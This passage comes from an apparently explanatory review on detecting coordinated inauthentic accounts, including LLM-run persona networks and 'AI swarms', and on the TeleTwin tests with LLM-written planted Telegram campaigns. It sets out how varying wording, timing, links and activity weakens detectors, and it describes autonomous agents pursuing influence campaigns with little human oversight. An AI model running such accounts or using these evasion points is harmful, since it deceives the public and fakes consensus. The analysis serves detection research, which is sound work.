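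Some groups of real people set out to deceive. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (2023) describes 75 campaigns during India's 2019 general election, in which party organisers used WhatsApp groups to distribute ready-made tweets. Volunteers pasted these from their personal accounts at a set time to push a hashtag onto Twitter's list of trends. In total, 244,000 users posted 2.3 million tweets for the campaigns.

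A reviewer therefore has to consider authenticity and harm separately from coordination. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) describes how teenagers on TikTok reserved seats at a 2020 Trump rally in Tulsa with no intention of going. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because it involved no fake accounts and did not mislead Facebook users. Platforms also disagree about the same campaign. Google and Twitter classed the pro-Beijing network Spamouflage as an influence operation, while Reddit found its posts poor and one-sided but not against the rules. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports only limited success in automatically separating authentic from inauthentic coordination, or harmless from harmful.

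### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Operations are rare, so even a low error rate produces many false flags. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 accounts belong to an operation, and a detector finds 80% of them but also flags 1% of the other accounts. It flags 800 operation accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so its precision is 800/10,790, or 7.4%. Finding all 1,000 would raise precision only to 9.1%. For half the flags to be correct, the detector would have to cut its false-flag rate from 1% to 0.08%.

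The tests by Vargas and colleagues show the same effect. The classifier's precision on operations it had not seen in training was 0.602 with three legitimate samples per operation sample, and 0.283 with nine. Tripling the legitimate samples would by itself reduce 0.602 to about 0.34, so the greater rarity of operations explains most of the drop. The second test also used fewer operations for training, which may explain the rest. Operations are much rarer on a real platform than in either test. The example above has 999 innocent accounts for each guilty one.

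A detector can have high precision on test data simply because most of the test accounts belong to an operation. Silva and colleagues used nine sets of operation accounts with matched controls, and removed accounts with too little activity to compare. This left 2,822 operation accounts and 450 controls in the set from the United Arab Emirates, so picking accounts at random would give a precision of 86%.

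### Judging whole groups

Judging groups instead of accounts can remove nearly all the false flags, but only if the detector's errors are independent. Suppose the million accounts fall into 5,000 groups of 200, five of which make up the operation, and we flag a group if the detector flags at least half its members. An operation group would have about 160 flagged members and an innocent group about two, so we would flag all five operation groups and almost never flag an innocent one.

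In practice, errors also come in groups. Fans of one singer resemble one another, so a detector that flags one of them will probably flag the rest. If it flags every member of 1% of innocent groups, it flags 50 innocent groups and five guilty ones. Precision is again only 9.1%, and the innocent groups contain 10,000 people. But a reviewer examining groups has 55 cases instead of 10,790, and can see patterns that aren't visible in any single profile.

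A group correctly identified as an operation can still include real users. If 40 of its 200 accounts belong to real people with similar interests, suspending the whole group punishes 40 innocent people. A reviewer should therefore check each member's own part in the shared activity. If doubt remains, cancelling the suspicious likes or follows, as Facebook did with CopyCatch, is safer than closing the account.

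### Corroborating evidence

Evidence is most useful if the detector has not already used it. Suppose a username pattern occurs in 40% of operation accounts and 0.4% of innocent ones. Among the 10,790 flagged accounts, 320 operation accounts and 40 innocent ones would have it, so 89% of the flagged accounts with the pattern would belong to the operation. This calculation assumes that the pattern is as rare among falsely flagged accounts as among innocent accounts in general. If the falsely flagged accounts belong to fans who put the same singer's name in their usernames, the pattern provides almost no evidence of an operation.

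*Sign-up times* can reveal accounts created in bulk. If a network's sign-ups were spread evenly over five years, only about one account in 43,800 would date from any given hour, so it would be remarkable if 150 of a cluster's 200 accounts had signed up in the same hour. But a protest, an election or a celebrity's arrival on the platform can also bring in thousands of people at once, and an operator who buys old accounts avoids the pattern.

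*Name patterns* can suggest a common operator. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes a cluster whose usernames all began with the same political candidate's name. But genuine supporters and company branches also choose matching names, and some platforms suggest usernames in a standard format. Reuse of one name by several accounts has fewer innocent explanations. Pacheco and colleagues found six accounts that took turns using seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and apparently sought donations from both sides.

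*Later suspension* shows that the platform also objected to an account, but suspension records include only the accounts that the platform already catches. Facebook had not previously detected most of the accounts that SynchroTrap caught, so a test based on earlier suspensions would have counted them as false alarms. Pacheco and colleagues found 23 accounts that had all used the name of a banned persona within five days, and 21 of them were still active. A lack of suspensions is also weak evidence of innocence. Among the British pension campaigners, suspensions became rarer as coordination increased, which Nizzoli and colleagues suggest might indicate a genuine grassroots campaign.

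Shared advertising text links accounts to a common source, but not necessarily to a common operator. *Trend Alert* (2021) found that repeated tweets made up more than 20% of the content in all 75 of the Indian campaigns, and in almost none of the ordinary city hashtags used for comparison. The repeated text showed that the campaigns were coordinated, but volunteers posted it. Payment details can be more revealing. Some of the TikTok accounts asked for donations through the same PayPal link, which is suspicious if they present themselves as unrelated people, but not if they openly support the same charity.

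### Labelled samples and planted groups

Researchers measure a detector's accuracy either on human-labelled accounts or on artificial groups planted in real data. Labelling a random sample of flagged accounts estimates precision, and works better with unmarked control accounts mixed in, as in Fraudar's Twitter test. Labelling is a poor way to find what the detector missed. In the example of a million accounts, 200 operation accounts remain among 989,210 unflagged ones, so reviewers would have to label about 50,000 unflagged accounts to find ten.

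Labels also depend on what reviewers can recognise and where they look. The students who checked CatchSync's results saw one profile at a time, and Feng and colleagues labelled accounts that the detectors themselves had picked out. Labels from a platform's own investigations may draw on private data, but they cover only the operations it discovered. They also don't record which accounts worked together, as Silva and colleagues point out. Silva and colleagues' best method had an average ROC-AUC of about 0.75 over the nine sets, with a high of 1.0 on a Venezuelan operation and a low of 0.34 on an Iranian one. The low score could mean that the method failed or that the Iranian accounts did not coordinate through the retweets, hashtags and links it examined, and the labels are not enough to tell which.

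Some labels come from an earlier detector. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) reuse the British election data in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, with labels from the method of Nizzoli and colleagues. They stress that these labels indicate only coordination, because the data cannot show whether the accounts are authentic. A new detector that agreed with such labels would reproduce the old method's results, including its mistakes.

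Planted groups avoid the labelling problem, and the experimenter can vary their size, timing and camouflage to see when detection fails. They measure recall directly, but only for operations that behave as the experimenter imagined. Some of the surrounding accounts may also belong to real, undiscovered operations, and a detector that flags those is wrongly penalised. Planting can also test fairness. *TeleTwin* (2026) adds artificial campaigns to real Telegram channels and measures whether false flags fall more heavily on one political side. Precision on a live platform depends on how common operations are there, which planted tests cannot show.

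### Evidence that an LLM runs the accounts

Proving that accounts are coordinated does not show whether people, a script or an LLM runs them, because all three can follow the same customers or repost the same messages. Nizzoli and colleagues found almost no relationship between coordination and automation scores. In two of the three cases where Pacheco and colleagues could check for automation, most of the coordinated accounts had scores typical of humans. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found 11 coordinated groups, eight of which did almost nothing but retweet. According to the paper, this may suggest automation, but confirming it would take further analysis. Retweets are especially uninformative because they contain no new text, and a person or a script can produce them as easily as an LLM.

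Different observations narrow down the possibilities to different degrees.

| Observation | What it suggests | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text at fixed intervals | A script | Volunteers pasting from a template |
| Sensible replies to unexpected questions | A person or an LLM | Either |
| Such replies from hundreds of accounts, within seconds and at all hours | An LLM | A large staff working in shifts |
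| A chatbot's refusal message posted by mistake | An LLM wrote the text | A person or script chose where to post it |
| A model provider's logs that match the accounts' posts and actions | An LLM runs the accounts | A person approves each action |

Automatic detection of LLM-driven accounts is not reliable enough to decide a case alone. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research from 2019 to 2024 that includes a detector with over 98% accuracy in controlled tests, but also LLM-enhanced bots that evaded detection up to 29.6% of the time. Behaviour is ambiguous too. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compared 1,140 coordinated AI bots with 1,140 human accounts. The bots varied their actions over time about as much as the humans did, and varied their content more. Varied content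 could come from an LLM, but also from a simple script that reposts headlines on many subjects.

*Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) cites Yang and Menczer, who uncovered a large network of Twitter bots that was managed through ChatGPT and involved in cryptocurrency scams. A company that provides a model can link accounts to it by comparing its records with public posts, but no company has such records if the operator runs an open-weight model on private machines. Investigators would then need the operator's software, instructions or server logs. This evidence would show that the accounts are AI-operated only if it revealed that the model chose their actions as well as their text.

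## How variation between accounts weakens each detection signal

A script makes its accounts alike in many ways, and a detector needs to find only one of these similarities. An LLM can easily remove several of them, but the accounts must still perform their task. Variation therefore weakens a detector more when it measures something the operator can change freely than when it measures something the task requires.

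### What an operator can vary cheaply

Wording is the easiest feature to vary, and a detector that looks for copied text finds nothing once a model has rephrased every post. *TeleTwin* also lists an older tactic among the surface signals that LLMs make easy to avoid: many accounts pushing the same content into a trending topic at the same time. This seems only partly right, because the accounts can vary their sentences but must still use the same hashtag within a short time to make it trend.

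Operators can easily vary personas, but they have less freedom to vary timing, because a customer who has paid for 1,000 followers by Friday expects them by then. Cao and colleagues discuss operators who try to escape SynchroTrap by spreading their actions over a longer period, or over more targets and internet addresses. They argue that such attacks are less profitable because they need more resources and bring in less revenue.

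Side activity is everything an account does apart from its task, such as following a football club or replying to a stranger about the weather. Scripts could already add random links as camouflage, but an LLM can choose links that fit the account's persona. These links make the account more convincing to a reviewer and also change its out-degree and hubness.

The operator's purpose fixes some of what the accounts do. Accounts that sell follows must follow the customers, and accounts that support a candidate must eventually argue for that candidate. A model can choose what each account says and when it acts, but it cannot choose whom to promote without defeating that purpose.

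### The warning about AI swarms

The best-known warning is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memory, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, and adapt in real time. The agents also need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

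Detectors of coordinated behaviour generally look for activity that is "suspiciously similar" across accounts and therefore unlikely to be independent, a claim for which the paper cites work by Pacheco and colleagues on coordinated networks. The paper also argues that realistic profile pictures, slang that suits the context and irregular posting rhythms can remove the synchrony that older detectors flag. It reports no test of a detector against a swarm, so this second claim is an argument and a forecast, not a measured failure rate.

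The argument is plausible, but it covers only pictures, slang and rhythm, which an operator can easily vary. It doesn't address whom the accounts promote. Schroeder and colleagues still want platforms to scan live traffic continuously for improbable coordination, to make attacks more expensive and easier to discover. They also suggest testing detectors against simulated swarms, because defenders can't observe how a real swarm makes its decisions.

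*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, an October follow-up by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. This is only mildly reassuring, since an undetected swarm would leave no clear evidence either.

The follow-up also sets out a ladder of four levels:

1. People use a model to write, translate or vary messages.
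2. People direct a set of synthetic personas with different identities.
3. Agents adjust their messages and targets in response to engagement, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and redistribute the work among themselves.

A detector that relies on shared timing or shared targets loses little accuracy at the first level, where only the text has to change, and could lose the most at the third and fourth. Schroeder and colleagues expect operations that combine people and models to appear before autonomous ones. In one form, real people with established accounts choose and repost material that a model has drafted, so a centrally supported campaign looks like scattered grassroots opinion. Because these accounts belong to different people, they differ in age, friends and habits.

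Varying accounts is also harder in some languages than in others. The follow-up describes large gaps between models' performance in English and in African languages, and the resulting factual and cultural errors can reveal that a persona is AI-operated. However, the same gaps weaken automated moderation in those languages, so defenders can't count on an advantage there.

### What happens to the four assumptions

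Variation between accounts does not remove the *shared task*, because accounts without a common purpose are not an operation. The follow-up includes a common campaign objective in its definition of a swarm, even where the messages and personas look independent. However, the defender may not be able to observe the task. Purchased follows are visible as links in the graph, but finding a shared opinion requires interpreting the posts.

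Variation between accounts weakens the *similarity* signal most, because most of the features a detector might plot come from wording, persona, timing and side activity. Fraudar depends on similarity least, because camouflage does not lower a block's score.

The *rarity* signal can fail in two ways. Side activity can move the accounts into the crowded part of the histogram, where they look like everyone else. The operation can also form the largest cluster itself. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) points out that in a targeted attack, the AI-written posts on a topic could cluster densely by meaning, while the scattered posts of real users look like outliers. The group is then very easy to see, but a program that treats the largest cluster as normal flags the real users instead.

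*Diverse majority* is an assumption about ordinary users, so variation among the fakes does not affect it directly. However, fakes can imitate the real users who are exceptions to it. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to reproduce the statistical patterns of genuine grassroots movements, whose activity often comes in bursts. A detector might still find such a swarm, but neither its shape nor its timing would distinguish it from real activists. Real people may also become more alike if many of them use similar models to help write their posts, for instance because they write in a second language.

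### A group spread over many bins

For histograms, we can calculate how fast variation erases a group. Suppose an operation has *n* accounts spread evenly over *K* bins, and each of those bins would contain *b* ordinary accounts on average. The whole region then holds about *Kb* ordinary accounts. If those accounts fall into the bins independently, their total follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The operation adds *n* accounts, so the excess, measured in standard deviations, is

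*n* / √(*Kb*).

The table applies this to 200 accounts, with four ordinary accounts expected in each bin. The last column assumes that the defender's estimate of the number of ordinary accounts is typically off by 5%.

| Bins | Ordinary accounts expected | Excess if the region is known | Excess with a 5% background error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 400 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 1 | 0.1 |

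In one bin, the group is impossible to miss. Over 100 bins, each bin gains only two accounts, or one standard deviation, so no single bin looks odd and only the total stands out. Over 10,000 bins, even the total is ordinary. (A grid of 40 by 80 has only 3,200 bins, but three features with 24 bins each make 13,824.)

Larger operations are easier to detect. With 10,000 bins, an operation of 1,000 accounts would produce an excess of five standard deviations if the defender knew where to look and had a perfect estimate of the background.

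In practice, the defender doesn't know which bins to add up, and searching for them produces false patterns. Suppose a histogram has 3,200 bins that average four ordinary accounts each, and there are no fakes. By chance alone, the 100 fullest bins would together contain about 900 accounts instead of 400, an excess of 25 standard deviations. So a real excess of 10 standard deviations isn't evidence of fakes if the defender was free to pick any 100 bins.

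The search becomes manageable if the group has a simple shape. A 40-by-80 grid contains about 2.7 million rectangles, and chance would rarely produce an excess above six standard deviations in any of them, so a group that filled a 10-by-10 square would still stand out. EagleMine similarly restricts its search to connected islands. The restriction helps if the accounts vary around a common centre, but fails if they are scattered across the grid.

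A poor estimate of the background matters more as the region grows. Chance variation increases with the square root of the number of ordinary accounts, but a 5% error in the estimate increases in proportion to the number itself. With 100 bins, the error is 20 accounts, as large as the chance variation, but with 10,000 bins it is 2,000 accounts, ten times the size of the operation. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces the chance variation relative to the total but does not correct a curve with the wrong shape. Real networks also have many bumps that no smooth curve predicts, such as the spike of newcomers who followed 20 suggested users.

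Adding a feature to the histogram helps only if the fakes are alike in that feature. If they vary in it as much as ordinary users do, the region has more bins with fewer ordinary accounts in each, and *Kb* stays the same. The excess doesn't change either, but there are more regions to search. The few available dimensions are therefore better used for features that the operation's task constrains.

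### Position and tightness

Variation between accounts can make a group's members less alike, and it can move the whole group closer to the majority. One factor in EagleMine's suspiciousness score, the group's divergence from the main island, shows how much each change matters.

The table uses the one-feature formula given earlier for normal distributions. The standard deviation is 1 for the majority and 0.1 for a tight group. The last column applies the excess formula to 200 fakes among a million ordinary accounts, counting all accounts within two group standard deviations of the group's centre.

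| Group | Divergence | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Tight, at distance 3 | 6.31 | 4.4 |
| As spread out as the majority, at distance 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Tight, at the centre | 1.81 | 0.5 |
| As spread out as the majority, at the centre | 0 | 0.2 |

Spreading the distant group out lowers its score from 6.31 to 4.5, while moving it to the centre lowers the score to 1.81. In the formula, distance contributes δ²/2 and tightness contributes mainly ln(1/σ), which grows slowly. A group at the centre would have to be about 150 times as tight as the majority to reach the 4.5 that a loose group gets from distance alone. Losing similarity therefore lowers the score much less than losing rarity.

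But the score applies only to groups that the program has already isolated, and the last column shows how optimistic that assumption is. With one feature, 200 loosely spread accounts at distance 3 are mixed in with about 159,000 ordinary ones. The tight group at the centre also has about 159,000 ordinary accounts around it, and EagleMine's pruning would remove that group anyway. The defender can find a group only if it is both tight and distant, or if a second feature reduces the number of ordinary accounts around it. Once the program has found a group, its rank depends mostly on its position.

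Too much variation can also make a group detectable. A group centred on the majority's mean but with twice its standard deviation has a divergence of 0.81, because too many of its members have extreme values. Accounts blend in only if they vary as real users do, and an operator outside the platform may not know how real users vary on features such as login times.

### Reach against density

However much the accounts differ in wording, persona and hobbies, they still serve the same customers. The earlier block, in which 200 accounts send 4,000 links to the same 20 customers, therefore keeps its unweighted Fraudar density of 18.2.

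The task can also vary between accounts. Suppose each account follows only two of the 20 customers. The block then has 400 links and a density of 1.8. If the customers are assigned at random, about four in five pairs of accounts share no customer, so a method that compares pairs of accounts finds little similarity. CatchSync doesn't need shared customers, but two links are too few for it to evaluate an account.

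This reduces the number of followers each customer gets from 200 to 20. To deliver 200 again, the operator needs more accounts.

| Customers per account | Accounts needed for 200 followers each | Density | Average customers shared by two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 18.2 | 20 |
| 10 | 400 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 800 | 4.9 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

If each of *n* accounts follows *s* of *m* customers, the density is *ns*/(*n* + *m*), which is always below *s*. The number of accounts needed for a given reach is proportional to 1/*s*, so halving the customers per account doubles the number of accounts. This roughly halves the density but cuts the average overlap between two accounts, *s*²/*m*, to a quarter, so pairwise comparison fails sooner than a search for dense blocks.

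The group can escape detection while its density is still above 2. Hooi and colleagues note that a fraudulent block much sparser than the densest normal blocks is unlikely to be detected. In the earlier example of Fraudar's search, the 1,000 ordinary accounts and their 1,000 targets have a density of 5.0 on their own, slightly higher than that of the group whose accounts each serve five customers. Real networks contain far denser areas, such as the block that Fraudar returned on Twitter, so an operation of this size might not need to reduce its links at all.

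Hooi and colleagues also derive a limit on undetected links. Let λ be the smallest share of any customer's links that come from the fakes, and let *g* be the weighted score of the block that Fraudar returns. A group of *n* accounts and *m* customers can escape detection only if it has no more than

2(*n* + *m*) × *g* × ln(*n*/λ + 5)

links. When accounts far outnumber customers, this is in effect a limit on the links per account, and it grows only slowly as *n* increases. An operator can therefore still reach any total by adding accounts, and the protection is only as good as the price of an account.

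A University of Cambridge index tracks the price of verifying fake accounts by text message on more than 500 platforms, and *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds* (Min, 2025) reports prices as low as 8 cents. At 8 cents, verifying 200 accounts costs $16 and verifying 2,000 costs $160. The 4,000 follows would have sold for between $16 and $86 at the prices that Stringhini and colleagues found in 2013. If those prices still held, a seller who used each account for only two customers would lose money on verification alone. The comparison is rough because the two sets of prices are 12 years apart and verification is only part of the cost of an account. A government that pays for propaganda also doesn't need to make a profit.

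LLMs have a limited effect on this calculation because they make text and personas cheaper but don't supply phone numbers or internet addresses. In the follow-up, Schroeder and colleagues write that experiments have shown small models can produce political messages cheaply on ordinary hardware, but that this doesn't establish what a whole campaign would cost.

### When the aim is persuasion

The trade-off between reach and density assumes that customers want fakes to be a noticeable share of their followers. The limit on undetected links loosens only slowly as that share shrinks. For 200 accounts, lowering λ from a half to a hundredth raises the limit by about 65%.

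Variation between accounts matters much more if the operation does not need links to common targets. Schroeder and colleagues describe agents that enter communities and tailor their appeals to local beliefs, and the follow-up adds that they could answer criticism and build credibility over time. An account that persuades people in conversation may not need a large following, and 200 such accounts could each work in a different community. A graph of accounts and communities would then have 200 links and 400 nodes, a density of 0.5 links per node, so a search for dense blocks would not find these accounts.

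High counts also don't guarantee influence. Schroeder and colleagues cite findings that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. An operator who concludes that volume is wasted will care less about the counts that Fraudar and CopyCatch protect.

Still, much of the harm that Schroeder and colleagues fear comes from what they call synthetic consensus, the impression that many independent people agree. Several accounts have to speak to the same audience to create that impression, and they are also expected by Schroeder and colleagues to like posts so that a view looks widely supported. Accounts that repeatedly appear in the same discussions, or like the same posts, share targets again. However, the group in any one discussion may be so small that it is hard to distinguish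 from a chance overlap.

Two signals remain for detecting accounts that never interact with each other. A platform can check whether the accounts share internet addresses, devices or payment details. Using an LLM doesn't make these more varied. Researchers outside the platform usually see only the posts, so they have to look for the same argument in different wording by measuring semantic similarity, which is how close texts are in meaning. Experiments are needed to show whether this works, but even a perfect measure would group the accounts with every real person who holds the same opinion.

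## Tests on LLM-written campaigns with known members

Measuring how well semantic similarity works requires campaigns whose members are known. For *TeleTwin*, published in October 2026, researchers used an LLM to create such campaigns and planted them among real Telegram channels. A Telegram channel broadcasts its owner's posts to subscribers, and other channels can forward those posts to their own subscribers.

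### The planted campaigns

The real data consist of 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, mostly in English and Russian, from March to August 2025. About a fifth of the messages concern the conflicts in Gaza and between Israel and Iran, and the channels take many sides. The researchers added 5, 10 or 20 invented channels to the data at a time, without posting anything on Telegram.

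Each invented channel copied the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day about that day's headlines, with campaign posts promoting a fictional claim mixed in. Some claims named an invented organisation, such as a relief group that supposedly diverted aid convoys. Others were vague rumours, such as one that a new humanitarian corridor would open. Posts spreading vague rumours are harder to match because they share no rare name.

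The researchers tested 20 kinds of campaign and generated each one three times with new text. The campaigns differed in several ways:

- *Wording*: the channels copied one text, paraphrased it, paraphrased it in two languages (half English, half Russian), or restated the claim in their own personas.
- *Timing*: they posted within five minutes of one another or over six hours.
- *Links*: their posts contained a common web address or none.
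- *Intensity*: each channel published four campaign posts a day or only one.
- *Period*: the campaign ran in a calm fortnight in July or in the first two weeks of the June war between Israel and Iran.

These channels are closer to the hybrids described earlier than to AI-operated accounts, because the model wrote the posts but the experiment's schedule set their number and timing.

### Five detectors and one score

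Each detector looks for a different kind of match between posts from two channels.

| Detector | Two posts match if they |
|---|---|
| Identical text | have the same text and appear within an hour |
| Shared link | contain the same web address and appear within an hour |
| Synchrony | appear in the same two-minute interval |
| Similar wording | have largely the same words and word pairs and appear within six hours |
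| Similar meaning | have nearly the same meaning and appear within six hours |

The synchrony detector counts only matches beyond what the two channels' activity levels predict. To compare meaning, a language model turns each post into a vector, and two posts match if the cosine of the angle between their vectors is at least 0.85, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. The model handles English and Russian together, so a post can match its translation.

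As in the account-similarity networks of Pacheco and colleagues, matches become ties between channels. If two channels published *n*₁ and *n*₂ original posts, and *c* pairs of those posts match, the strength of the tie is

*c* / √(*n*₁*n*₂).

A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties.

Without the division, busy news channels would rank highest. Two channels that each publish 1,500 posts in a fortnight might have 90 matching pairs because they cover the same events. Two campaign channels that each publish four campaign posts and ten ordinary posts a day would have 196 posts each in that time. If every campaign post matches one from the other channel, they have only 56 matching pairs, but their tie is 56/196 = 0.29, against 90/1,500 = 0.06 for the news channels.

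### What the detectors found

The table gives the ROC-AUC for some of the campaigns, all with ten channels in the calm period. The rows with vague claims are labelled, and the others use named organisations.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared link | Synchrony | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copied, over six hours | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
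| Paraphrased, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, over six hours, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two languages, over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, over six hours, vague claim | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| The same, one campaign post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
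| Personas, over six hours, vague claim, one campaign post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The identical-text detector found every copied campaign, but its ROC-AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.53 once the channels reworded their posts. The ROC-AUC can fall below 0.5 because some real channels publish identical text. If all the campaign channels score zero and 18% of the real ones score above zero, the ROC-AUC is 0.41.

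Synchrony detection fell from 0.95–0.97 to 0.42–0.54 when the posts were up to six hours apart. The identical-text and shared-link detectors still worked because they use a wider window. Two posts at random times in a six-hour period are within an hour of each other 31% of the time, which gives about 17 matches over two weeks at four posts a day. They fall in the same two-minute interval only one time in 180, which gives about 0.3 matches. The width of the window therefore matters as much as the choice of signal when building a detector.

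The similar-wording detector lost accuracy more gradually. It was least accurate on small campaigns, scoring 0.63 for five channels that paraphrased a named claim, 0.88 for 10 and 0.95 for 20.

At four campaign posts a day, only the similar-meaning detector found every campaign. Its ROC-AUC rounded to 1.00 in all of them, including those in two languages and those during the war. At least 87% of the *K* channels it ranked highest belonged to the campaign, where *K* is the number of campaign channels.

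According to *TeleTwin*, an operator with an LLM can reword posts, stagger them and leave out links without giving anything up. That is true of rewording, but whether it is true of staggering posts and leaving out links depends on the task. Getting a hashtag to trend requires posts at about the same time, and an operator who is paid for visits to a website has to link to it. The claim was the only thing every campaign in the experiment had to keep, so it makes sense that the detector based on similar meaning worked best.

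### A high ROC-AUC with a poor top ten

With one campaign post a day, the similar-meaning detector still had a ROC-AUC of 0.94 for paraphrases and 0.87 for personas. But across the three versions of each campaign, its top-ten lists included only three campaign channels out of 30 for paraphrases and one out of 30 for personas, a precision of 0.10 and 0.03. Picking channels at random would give a precision of about 0.05.

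These figures are compatible because ROC-AUC measures the whole ranking, while precision among the top ten measures only the first ten places. The tests included up to 195 organic channels, meaning real ones outside the campaign. At a ROC-AUC of 0.94, the average campaign channel ranks above 94% of them, which leaves up to about 12 ahead of it, enough to fill the top ten.

The detector's average precision suggests that this is roughly what happened. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each campaign channel's place in the ranking. The table compares the reported values with those for a simple ranking that has a block of organic channels first, then all ten campaign channels, then all the other channels.

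| One campaign post a day | Paraphrases | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Reported ROC-AUC | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Organic channels ranked first in the simple arrangement | 12 | 25 |
| Average precision in the simple arrangement | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Reported average precision | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Quiet campaign channels score about as high as the most similar tenth of ordinary channels because few of their posts belong to the campaign. When each channel makes one campaign post and ten ordinary posts a day, the campaign posts contribute at most about 1/11 = 0.09 to the tie between two channels, so five such ties add up to 0.45. With four campaign posts a day, the total is 1.43. Among the real channels that the researchers later simulated, the median score was 0.14 in the first week of July, and one in ten scored above 0.44.

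This problem is manageable in a set of 205 channels. If the simple arrangement is right, an analyst would find the whole paraphrase campaign in the first 22 entries and the whole persona campaign in the first 35. But among 100,000 channels with the same spread of scores, about 6,000 would rank above the average member of the paraphrase campaign.

As with follows, an operator who makes each channel less active needs more channels to produce the same output. At one campaign post a day, it would take 40 channels to match the output of ten of the more active ones. The researchers did not test a campaign of that size. A channel's score includes only its five strongest ties, so the extra channels would raise it slightly.

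### Which channels the detector wrongly flagged

The researchers also set each detector's threshold so that it caught 80% of the campaign channels, then counted the organic channels it flagged. For campaigns with four campaign posts a day, the similar-meaning detector flagged at most 0.3% of organic channels. For the quiet persona campaign, it flagged 16.6%, or about 32 organic channels for eight campaign channels.

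These errors affected some communities much more than others:

| Perspective or type of channel | Organic channels flagged |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of public reports on the conflict | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian or Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

Channels that relay the same news agencies or echo the same state media were most at risk of being flagged. A detector tuned to catch quiet campaigns would therefore flag particular political communities, even though it has no information about anyone's politics.

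The pattern also changes with the detector. During the June war, the similar-wording detector flagged five of the only eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 8% of the Palestinian or Arab ones. These percentages are too rough to predict which side a detector would harm on another platform, but they show that a single overall error rate can hide large differences between communities. A platform should measure the rate separately for each community, and again whenever it changes the detector or the threshold.

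### When an LLM also writes the background

In the second setting, an LLM wrote most of the background as well. The researchers built a simulator that imitates 100 of the real channels, using each one's description and activity rates, with eight of its posts as examples. Every simulated hour, the LLM reads recent messages from a channel's usual sources and decides what to post and forward. Another 20 channels, run by official bodies and state media, contribute their real posts. The researchers then added campaigns with four campaign posts a day and ran each version twice over a simulated week.

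All five detectors failed. The similar-meaning detector had found the paraphrase campaign perfectly in real data, but here its ROC-AUC was 0.61 in one run and 0.58 in the other. The similar-wording detector reached 0.63 and 0.60, and the other three did no better than chance. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, the similar-meaning detector had to flag between 62 and 72 of the 120 organic channels, compared with 96 for random guessing.

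The main reason is that the simulated channels, which all reacted to the same headlines through the same model, were so alike. Their median score for similar meaning was 6.1 with no campaign present, about 40 times the real channels' 0.14. A score of 6.1 from five ties averages about 1.2 per tie, so a typical post had more than one near-equivalent in each of the five closest channels.

The campaign channels also had about 45 ordinary posts a day, up from ten. By the tie formula, this alone would reduce the campaign's contribution to a channel's score from 1.43 to 0.40. That would have made the campaign about as hard to find as the quiet ones, even among real channels. In the simulation, the background was about 6, so the extra 0.40 made little difference.

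The *diverse majority* assumption failed here. The campaign channels still shared a task and wrote similar posts, but everyone else's posts were similar too. *TeleTwin* warns that ordinary people's use of LLMs could also make posts on real platforms more alike.

The 40-fold difference may not carry over to real platforms, because one model wrote for all 100 simulated channels, while real people use different models, edit the results and have their own interests. The simulator also exaggerated what the channels had in common. In the first 24 days of June, 55% of its messages were about the war, compared with 38% of the real ones. A classifier trained to tell simulated posts from real ones reached a ROC-AUC of 0.96. The simulation did reproduce some real behaviour, such as the day-to-day rise and fall of attention to the war, but it reproduced similarity between channels worst. It is therefore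 better evidence that detectors need a diverse background than it is a guide to how diverse real platforms will be.

The researchers also let some simulated organic channels read the campaign's posts. In each run, 10 to 15 of these channels restated the campaign's claim in their own posts over the week, while none did so when they could not see the campaign. In each run with paraphrases, the detector flagged 11 of the 15 channels that had restated the claim. The researchers conclude that channels influenced by a campaign are among those most easily mistaken for its members. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because a detector that flags more than half of all organic channels would flag about eight of any 15.

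### Account-level detectors and simulated bots

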